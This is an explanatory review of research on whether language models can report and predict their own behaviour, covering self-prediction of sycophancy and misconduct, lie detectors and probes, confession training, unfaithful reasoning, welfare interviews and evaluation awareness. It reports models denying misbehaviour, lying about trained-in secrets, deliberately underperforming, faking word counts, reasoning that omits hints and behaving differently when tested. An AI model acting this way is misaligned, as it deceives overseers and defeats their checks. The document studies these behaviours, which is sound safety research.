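One of their tests measures sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong. A model answers 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons.

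Separately, the researchers describe the situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. They compare the predicted and measured rates in two ways. The correlation across subjects shows whether the model knows where it gives in more often, and the signed error shows whether its predictions are too high or too low:

signed error = average of (predicted rate − measured rate)

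Predictions can do well on correlation and badly on mean signed error, or the reverse. If the measured rates in three subjects are 10%, 20% and 30%, predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with them but have a mean signed error of −18 points. Predictions of 30%, 20% and 10% have a mean signed error of zero but rank the subjects in reverse order.

Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. Identical predictions can't rank the subjects, so the study scores them as a correlation of zero. When the model saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave in, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.37.

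The full study has nine tests. Besides sycophancy, they cover:

- discrimination in decisions such as loans and parole
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- exam accuracy
- reward hacking, in this case choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy when a customer demands it
- handing such customers over to a human agent
- blackmail and other serious misconduct in staged scenarios.

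The twelve model entries cover nine models, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen prediction methods. They chose the prompts using one set of conditions and scored the predictions on another. The table shows the main results, averaged over models and tests.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
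|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
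| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | No answers from any model | 0.53 |

The models gave nearly the same answers when asked again, so noise can't explain the 0.04. The brief descriptions may instead have made the models imagine different situations from those in the test. To check this, the researchers generated new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured the models' behaviour in those. The predictions fit the new scenarios better than the original test only on discrimination.

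### A positive correlation without self-knowledge

Some situations make almost every model misbehave more often, and a model that knows this can predict its own behaviour fairly well without knowing anything particular about itself. The correlation of 0.24 may therefore reflect this general knowledge rather than modest self-knowledge.

Suppose that 80% of the variance in a model's rates comes from differences between situations that affect all models alike, and the other 20% is specific to the model. Predictions that perfectly capture only the shared part will have a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with the model's actual rates, compared with √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for predictions that perfectly capture only the model-specific part. General knowledge about models can therefore produce a higher correlation than perfect knowledge of how this model differs from others.

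The generic-agent control provides the same information but asks about capable AI agents in general instead of the model itself. If a model has useful knowledge of its own tendencies, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general. With the exact items, the answers about itself predicted slightly worse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.03, so any advantage of asking about the model itself is small.

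One objection is that a model may answer the generic question by predicting what it would do itself. Equal scores would then not rule out self-knowledge. A preliminary experiment on exam accuracy provides some evidence of this. Six models predicted the results of other, named models, but their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than those of the named model (0.21), probably because reading a question triggers the same processing whichever model the question is about.

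Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared each model's predictions about itself with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the models had used knowledge specific to themselves, that gap should have been larger, however they arrived at their answers. This comparison is also fairer than the one between 0.24 and 0.35, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors.

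The outside analyst may have beaten the models simply because it is better at reading data. In a similar test that addresses this possibility, six models each read the records of all six and predicted the remaining rates. They did no better with their own records (0.24) than with the others' (0.25).

These results mean little for a test on which all models behave alike, so the study estimates how much of the reliable variation is peculiar to a model:

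self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. The share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy. Self-knowledge should be most visible in the airline tests, where the models did predict better when asked about themselves (0.11 against −0.09 for breaking the policy, and 0.22 against 0.02 for handing customers over). But the two tests score the same recorded conversations, with only seven conditions each, and the other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so their predictions may be poor because long conversations are hard to forecast.

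The most capable models showed no detectable improvement over smaller ones. On the four tests that allow the comparison, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the most capable models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### The favourable bias

Models give different rates when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their self-reports were 15 percentage points lower than their reports about a generic agent when they were given a description of the test, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is to their credit, their self-reports were 7 points higher, so the models weren't just giving lower numbers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with a generic agent after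 seeing the test results, so it is exploratory. They had predicted in advance that self-reports would be too low on average in each of eight tests, and the results confirmed this.

A more flattering answer isn't always less accurate. On reward hacking, which had the largest gap (32 points), the self-reports were on average 2 points too low and the generic reports 31 points too high. Over all nine tests, asking about a generic agent reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the average absolute error was 27 points, compared with 25 for self-reports. The net bias was smaller than the typical error because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, as in the American income data.

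The averages also leave out cases where a model never misbehaved, because they have no variation to predict. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of the 24 staged scenarios, so a prediction of 0% would have been right. The 19 points therefore apply only to models that misbehave at least occasionally.

Describing a behaviour more explicitly can make models deny it more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking was 75% with the short description, but fell to zero when the description made clear that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%.

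### Methods for sensitive questions

People also under-report behaviour that reflects badly on them, such as drug use, and survey researchers have developed methods of asking that don't require an open admission. Blandfort and Pawar tried several of these methods.

In a paired comparison, the model reads two situations, such as a dispute about law and one about algebra, and picks the one in which it is more likely to take a given action. The researcher repeats this for many pairs, swaps the order in half of the trials to cancel any preference for the first option, and ranks the situations by how often the model chose them. The model doesn't have to estimate a rate, but the ranking can't show whether the behaviour is common or rare.

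Paired comparison raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22 when the models had only descriptions. On the test of forbidden tools, where every model had predicted 0% throughout, paired comparison gave a correlation of 0.21. Asking directly about AI agents in general gave 0.26 on the same test, so the gain doesn't require self-knowledge. The study didn't include a paired comparison about AI agents in general, which would have been the proper control. Once the models saw the exact items, paired comparison did no better than asking for a rate.

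The list experiment hides the admission inside a count:

1. The model reads a short list of behaviours and reports how many of them it would do, without saying which.
2. In separate conversations, it reads the same list with the sensitive behaviour added and again reports only the number.
3. The researcher subtracts the first average from the second.

If the average count rises from 2.1 to 2.3, the estimated rate of the sensitive behaviour is 20%, but no single answer shows whether the model would do it.

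However, this method is noisy. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each version runs 100 times, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points for a single situation. Blandfort and Pawar tried the method with six smaller models on four tests, using 100 runs per situation and about half of all their prediction calls. They dropped it after finding an average correlation with behaviour of 0.00 (interval −0.09 to 0.10).

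In a survey of people, a list experiment works if respondents know the answer but would rather not give it. It can't recover a model's rates of a behaviour if the model has no information about them. The method's failure therefore suggests that the models lack this information rather than conceal it. It doesn't prove this, because a model that has learned to deny a behaviour may keep denying it even when the question lets it avoid a direct admission. Slang wording that described the behaviour as normal did stop Llama 4 Maverick from denying it on the forbidden tools test, with a correlation of 0.47. The same wording produced no usable results from the other models, and a developer couldn't know in advance which model it would work on.

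### Training a model on its own record

Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) might give a model the self-knowledge it lacks. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on its own measured answers to yes-or-no questions. Each example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the measured rate. To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, they scored how much more often a model claims a behaviour when the claim requires a "yes" than when it requires a "no", a difference that varies widely between models.

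All four models improved on kinds of questions they hadn't seen in training. The correlation for DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from −0.17 to about 0.72. But training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference between "yes" and "no" versions shifted by about 27 percentage points, so the model had partly learned to describe how it behaved before training. For DeepSeek the shift was only 4 points. A developer could measure the behaviour again and repeat the training, but each round may change the behaviour further.

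The training did not produce consistent gains across the other tests. On discrimination, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. The correlation between the other models' average and Gemma's behaviour also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of about 0.29 that is specific to Gemma's self-reports. On sycophancy, Gemma's self-reports got worse.

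Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training method from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which teaches a model to predict a property of its next reply, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy on unseen prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behaviour only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that information about the next reply is already present while the model processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to an answer, whereas a rate over many situations isn't present in any single calculation. They did not look inside the models to test this.

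### Preferences that do predict behaviour

Other researchers have found that stated preferences predict behaviour well in particular settings. At the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed developers for *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, choosing the one in each pair with the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to donate to. For each model, the ranking from the comparisons and the ranking from the donation advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

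This is good evidence that the models' advice is consistent with their stated preferences, but it probably wouldn't pass the generic-agent control as evidence of self-knowledge. The two questions are nearly the same, and a model can answer both from what it has read about the recipients. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that preferences over other outcomes, such as saving human or animal lives, were "generally pretty similar across models". If donation preferences are similar too, a model's ranking would predict other models' advice almost as well as it predicts the model's own. Slama and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they don't need it to study whether preferences affect behaviour.

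The link between stated preferences and behaviour was weaker when the behaviour was less like the question about preferences. The models answered reading questions for a user who promised to donate the prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, but the clearer difference was under one percentage point. One model refused more often for recipients it ranked low (a correlation of 0.69). Another refused more often for recipients it ranked high (−0.54), so its stated preferences would have led to the wrong forecast. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks with tools, although the samples were too small to reveal a slight one.

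Models' answers tend to be more consistent with each other than with their actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used some of seven models' choices between outcomes to predict their remaining choices, with 94.4% accuracy on average, but reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) has more encouraging results. It infers a model's belief about a case from some of its responses and uses that belief to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions explained about 60–80% of the variance, even in new subject areas and with new wording. A suitable control would test whether another model's beliefs about the same cases predict the responses equally well.

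Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, come closer to such a control. They ranked each model's values by what it expressed in answers to 43,960 chat questions, and the rankings predicted held-out comparisons with 62.4% to 88.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In a small test with 20 pairs of values, differences between two models' rankings also appeared in longer conversations for some pairs of models but not for others. General knowledge of AI systems can't predict how two of them will differ, so the pairs whose differences reappeared would pass the control. However, the rankings come from observed answers rather than self-reports, so they show that past behaviour can predict future behaviour but not whether the models know their own values.

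### Tests of privileged access

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a "privileged access hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model asked in the right way can use internal information about its behaviour that outsiders can't reliably recover by watching it.

Binder and colleagues provide the main evidence in favour. They trained one model to predict its own replies and, as a cross-model control, another to predict the first model's replies. The first model did better. One weakness is that the second model had only a limited number of examples from which to learn the first model's habits. Another is that models tend to predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that found no advantage beyond this similarity.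 The paper's interpretation is that models predict themselves better than other models can, but that this doesn't show that they monitor their own processing. Whatever explains it, the advantage concerns single replies, and Blandfort and Pawar found that training on single replies did not carry over to predicting rates across situations.

Some apparent introspection can be matched by another model given the same information. Researchers had reported that a language model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had four models judge the temperature behind sentences that they or other models had written. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models reflecting on their own sentences did no better than outside models given the same prompt and text.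 The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar, in which models' judgements of sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment designed so that general knowledge about AI systems or people would not help models predict their own choices. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices in which each attribute of the options had a randomly assigned weight. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Models without the training could not guess these weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

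The trained models' predictions therefore drew on information specific to each model, but the source of that information isn't clear. It may have come from the model's decision process itself, or from a fact about the model's preferences stored during training. Changing the weights with further training and asking again could help distinguish the two. A stored fact could then be out of date, while a prediction based on the decision process should change along with that process.

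## Asking models whether they lied

The question "Did you lie in your last message?" concerns one answer that is still in the conversation, whereas predicting a rate requires a model to know about many situations. To check the reply, a researcher must know whether the model's answer was a lie, not only whether it was false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, so their team at the UK AI Security Institute built cases where they had evidence of what the model believed.

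### Building lies that can be checked

The simpler cases are lies told on instruction. The team took trivia questions and kept those that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. It then asked each question with a prompt that encouraged honesty and again with one that led the model to lie through pressure, role play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by the lie if challenged. The labels aren't perfect, because a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief and so not be lying.

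The harder cases are models with a trained-in secret. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. Four more secrets come from AuditBench, a collection by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. Cooney and colleagues made their own versions in four steps:

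1. They wrote instructions that described the secret and told the model to deny it when asked.
2. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 generated questions, mixed with ordinary trivia.
3. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the responses to fit the intended behaviour better.
4. They removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited responses.

This produced 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Such a model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

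The team kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed the belief. But training might have taught the models to write such sentences without believing them, so the team also set tasks that depended on the secret without asking about it. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires knowing the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models used the gender they had been trained to assume in 60% of these cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

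Earlier test sets often lack such checks. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model has learned to do badly on a test without knowing it, its denial is false but isn't a lie. In a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, an AI reviewer disputed the answer key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

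### Reading the reasoning or the model's internals

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors, none of which relies on the model's own "yes" or "no". Two are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | What it examines | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies |
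|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The written reasoning and the answer, read by GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The team also tried the detectors on instructed lies by 31 open models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. Capability mattered more than size. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B are almost equally large, but Gemma scores 39 on the index and Qwen 16, and the Apollo probe reached 0.95 on Gemma and 0.74 on Qwen. The Did-You-Lie probe went against the trend,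 though, scoring 0.68 on Gemma and 0.76 on Qwen. Part of the judge's improvement on more capable models probably comes from having more text to read. Its lowest scores, 0.52 to 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 70B and older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering.

On trained-in lies, only the judge still did well, and its score is inflated because the team had selected runs whose reasoning revealed the lie. In survey terms, this is undercoverage, because the sample omits any lie that leaves no trace in the reasoning. Training seems to be the reason the Did-You-Lie probe did poorly, since the probe scored 0.85 when the team gave an ordinary model the gender secret as an instruction instead of training it in.

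Some of the failures also come from the cut-off score above which a detector reports a lie. The Apollo probe scores a trained-in lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time. But the team had set the cut-off using ordinary chat replies, and it barely separated these lies from honest answers. Choosing a better cut-off would require known lies from the model under test, which an evaluator normally doesn't have.

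### True and false admissions

Asking the model and believing its answer is much cheaper than any of these detectors. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The model admits it | The model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model did it | True admission | False denial |
| The model didn't do it | False admission | True denial |

The two error rates have different denominators:

false-denial rate = false denials / all cases in which the model did it

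false-admission rate = false admissions / all cases in which the model didn't do it

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their last response contained false statements or left out key facts. It has a third category for replies that are neither a clear yes nor a clear no, such as a model's statement that it wasn't allowed to answer the original question. The question's wording also matters, since a model that only left out facts can truthfully answer yes.

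False denials are common in models trained to keep a secret. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned 14 AuditBench models based on Llama 3.3 70B. On average, the models admitted their traits in 4%, 7% or 22% of answers, depending on how strongly the prompt encouraged disclosure, so the false-denial rate was at least 78%. Under a different method of training them not to confess, they admitted their traits in 0.3% of answers, even with the most direct prompt. These rates depend on how hard the developers trained the models to deny their traits, so they aren't estimates of false denial in ordinary models.

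To measure false admissions, Cooney and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about AuditBench traits that the models had not been trained to have. They asked 40 questions about each of four traits: inventing citations, steering users away from harming animals, flattering Anthropic's researchers and self-promotion. Llama 3.3 70B made 31 false admissions over the 160 questions, at a rate of 20% for each of the first three traits and 17.5% for self-promotion. Qwen 3.6 27B made four and Qwen 3.5 27B made one, and neither made more than one per trait.

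Llama's answers also changed with small differences in wording. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. A version of Llama that did have a hidden objective gave the same two answers, and it also claimed a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had trained it to have.

Open questions seem to produce fewer false admissions. Prasanna and colleagues asked a control model with no implanted trait questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", and a grader checked its answers for each of 14 traits. Even under the most direct prompt, the grader found 12 of the traits in at most 1.5% of answers each, including three that Llama had admitted on 20% of the yes-or-no questions. It found the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional bonds with users, in 16.5% each. When pressed to name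 a goal, the control model often made one up about engaging users or promoting its developer, which partly matched those two traits. The comparison with the yes-or-no questions isn't exact, because the models and prompts differed, but a model can't admit a specific trait in reply to an open question just by agreeing.

A low false-admission rate isn't enough to make a model's answers useful, because a model that always says "no" makes no admissions at all, true or false. The Qwen models that rarely made false admissions are the same ones that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny real secrets. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the rates of both false admissions and false denials, using the same questions.

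### When wrongdoing is rare

Suppose a model lies in 100 of 10,000 conversations. When asked afterwards, it admits 90 of the lies, so its false-denial rate is 10%. The highest false-admission rate for either Qwen model was 2.5%. At that rate, the model would also falsely admit lying in about 248 of the 9,900 honest conversations, and only 90 of its 338 admissions, or 27%, would be true. At Llama's rate of 20%, it would make 1,980 false admissions, and only 4% of all its admissions would be true.

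In general, if p is the share of conversations with a lie, d the false-denial rate and a the false-admission rate, then

share of admissions that are true = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a]

In this example, false admissions outnumber true ones unless the false-admission rate is below about 0.9%. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need more than 300 honest cases with no false admissions to be reasonably sure the rate is that low. Qwen 3.5 made no false admissions on three of the traits, but with only 40 questions per trait, its rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%.

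Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight, however rare the lies are. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the estimated share of lies but still can't tell which admissions are true. Admissions are therefore more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than as findings.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*,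 the researchers added this step in 25% of the training.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences whether or not the numbers were right. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met the requirement.

Ordinary training combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities in a single reward. If admitting a violation lowers that reward, the model may learn to hide its violations. Suppose a cheating answer earns 10 points if the model hides the cheating and 2 if it confesses. With a separate reward for honest confessions, the model keeps the 10 points either way and earns more by confessing. This removes the reason to hide the cheating, but the cheating itself is still rewarded. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing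 it.

OpenAI reports that the probability of a "false negative", in which the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, averaged 4.4% over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The false-denial rate defined above also depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of the cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some hacking tests the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations, which implies a false-denial rate of slightly over 10%. Neither source's figure covers false admissions, so they can't be used to calculate what share of confessions would be true in ordinary use.

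The most encouraging result comes from an experiment with a weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but those became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a grader. This may not hold for violations that leave no evidence in the conversation.

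OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, a stronger reward for honesty would do little to prevent them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training could make the model's normal answers worse, because it changes the same weights that produce them. The paper proposes putting honest reporting in a separate component that is switched off while the model does its work.

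### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

A model's written reasoning is also a self-report, since it describes how the model reached its answer. Every sentence in it can be accurate even if it leaves out the main cause of the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested for this kind of omission by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't.

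Newer results depend partly on which text researchers examine and how they grade it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models' reasoning often acknowledged hints that their final answers left out, so a transcript without the reasoning would make a model look less open. Its two graders classified 69.7% and 82.6% of the reasoning as faithful. The paper also describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but that study used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Research on ordinary questions without planted hints also found omissions.

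*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can omit one influence and still describe others accurately. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false. But the objection doesn't help an auditor who reads the reasoning to check whether the model used a forbidden source of information, because the reasoning omits the influence the auditor is looking for.

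Random variation can also make omissions look more common than they are. Suppose a model changes its answer 12% of the time when someone repeats the question without a hint, and the changes are spread evenly over three other options. It will switch to the hinted option 4% of the time by chance. If it switches to that option in 20% of the hinted runs, about a fifth of those switches would have happened anyway, and in those cases reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may not be leaving anything out. The reverse error, a false admission, occurs when the reasoning mentions a hint that didn't influence the answer.

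### Welfare interviews

Researchers can test a model's honesty by planting a hint or training in a secret, but they have no comparable way to check whether it is content. Anthropic still included a welfare assessment in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Model Welfare*, an online summary of the card, the assessment's interviews covered 18 topics across seven Claude models. Mythos Preview said that it didn't see serving users as servitude, that it wanted a way to end harmful conversations and some input into its training but no veto, and that it would accept retirement if Anthropic archived its weights.

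*Section 5*, another part of the summary, reports Anthropic's scores for models' consistency between interviews and their susceptibility to nudging, or how readily their answers followed an interviewer's suggestions. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the seven models and the hardest to nudge, and it rated its own circumstances mildly negatively. Anthropic also used probes to measure emotions in the model's internal activity. Positive wording lowered the sadness reading from 0.014 to 0.007, but the effect didn't last into the reply.

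These are reasonable tests for suggestion, but they can't rule out an effect of training. As with the personality questionnaires, consistent answers needn't be accurate, and a model trained to give a particular answer would also give it consistently and resist nudging. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, responded to welfare questions as if it had been trained how to answer them. He writes that Anthropic was investigating. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, Mythos Preview had told Anthropic's welfare team that the assessments couldn't be trusted, but that statement is no easier to verify than the rest of the interview.

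Besides interviewing the models, Anthropic compared the emotions they expressed with the probe readings. The correlations were positive but as low as 0.18. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether a model feels anything, because a probe may detect that the model is processing the idea of sadness, as it must to write a sad story.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was to be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's estimate was 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. Anthropic said this was because Opus 5 thinks it could deserve moral consideration even without being conscious. That explanation treats the 41% as the model's opinion rather than a measurement of its moral status. When Opus 5 had access to a draft of the system card and extensive internal documents, its estimate fell to between 15% and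 35%. Mowshowitz calls this stacking the deck. The documents may have given the model good reasons to change its estimate, or it may have moved towards what it took to be its developer's view, and the lower estimate is consistent with either.

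## Testing models that can tell they are being tested

Researchers interview models about their welfare openly, but most other safety tests imitate ordinary use. If a model recognizes such a test and behaves differently, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined it in a case study of four models and helped to build EvalDetectBench, a benchmark for it. OpenAI measured it in GPT-5.2.

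### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

The term "evaluation awareness" covers three things that people often confuse: a model being able to tell a test from real use, mentioning in its reasoning or reply that it could be in a test, and behaving differently because it has recognised the test. Only the third biases the measured rate of misbehaviour, so the results are still accurate if a model recognises every test but behaves as it always does.

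Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs, and misbehaves in 1% of the runs it recognises and 6% of those it doesn't. The test will show a rate of

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2%

In real use, the same model takes only 5% of conversations for tests, so its rate there is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 6% = 5.75%

The test therefore misses almost two-thirds of the misbehaviour. In general,

bias = (share recognised in tests − share taken for tests in real use) × (rate when recognised − rate when not)

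which in the example is 0.75 × (1 − 6) = −3.75 percentage points. The bias is zero if either factor is zero. Most research on evaluation awareness measures the first factor, because the second is much harder to measure. A high recognition rate shows that a test could be biased, but not that it is.

### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The team used Anthropic's Petri tool, in which a second model plays the user and makes up the responses of the software tools.

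A model can recognise such a test from clues in the task, like a request to make another AI system less inclined to protect itself, or in the environment, like a suspiciously convenient tool, an obviously fake file or user messages that don't read like a real person's. More realistic tests can remove clues in the environment, but clues in the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that worry evaluators arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. Souly and colleagues point out that clues in the task do little harm if tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks, since the model would then be equally suspicious in both and the first factor in the formula would be zero.

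To separate the two kinds of clue, the team needed real sessions for comparison. Staff at the institute use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the team reconstructed their sessions from the logs. It then compared three sets of transcripts:

- real tasks in the real environment, taken from these logs
- real tasks in a simulated environment, which the team produced by having a model summarise each logged task and running it again in the simulation
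- sabotage scenarios in the same simulated environment.

The first two sets contain the same tasks, so a model that can tell them apart must be using something other than the task. The simulation was a modified version of Petri. The team had intercepted Claude Code's requests to Anthropic's servers to copy its tools and how it manages long conversations.

The team measured recognition in two ways. In one, a pairwise comparison, a model read two transcripts in random order and picked the one more likely to come from a test. In the other, the team loaded a transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, and asked whether it came from a test. On real tasks, most models did worse than chance in the pairwise comparison. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The modified simulation was also more convincing than the original Petri, and Sonnet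 4.5 judged the original more test-like in 74% of pairs.

The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. The models often cited the sensitive situation and high stakes to explain their choice. So the team had removed most of the clues in the environment, but not those in the task. These comparisons covered only the three Claude models, not GPT-5.

Another weakness of the comparison on real tasks is that Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. The two Opus models could therefore have relied on differences between their own style and Sonnet's, so the 62% may not reflect only how realistic the simulation was.

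The team also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did this in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Mentioning a test doesn't necessarily mean the model firmly believed it was in one, and the models often still treated the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team couldn't see its full reasoning.

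These rates depend on which parts of a run the team counted. When a model refuses or voices suspicion, Petri's evaluator can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, so one run may have several branches. The team reported results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over branches. The last branch tends to contain fewer mentions because the evaluator has abandoned the branches where the model voiced suspicion. The model may still be suspicious in the last branch without saying so.

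The case study found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every run in the sample to be a false alarm. This is somewhat reassuring, but the second factor in the formula is still unknown. As Souly and colleagues acknowledge, a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody will catch it.

### A benchmark for recognition

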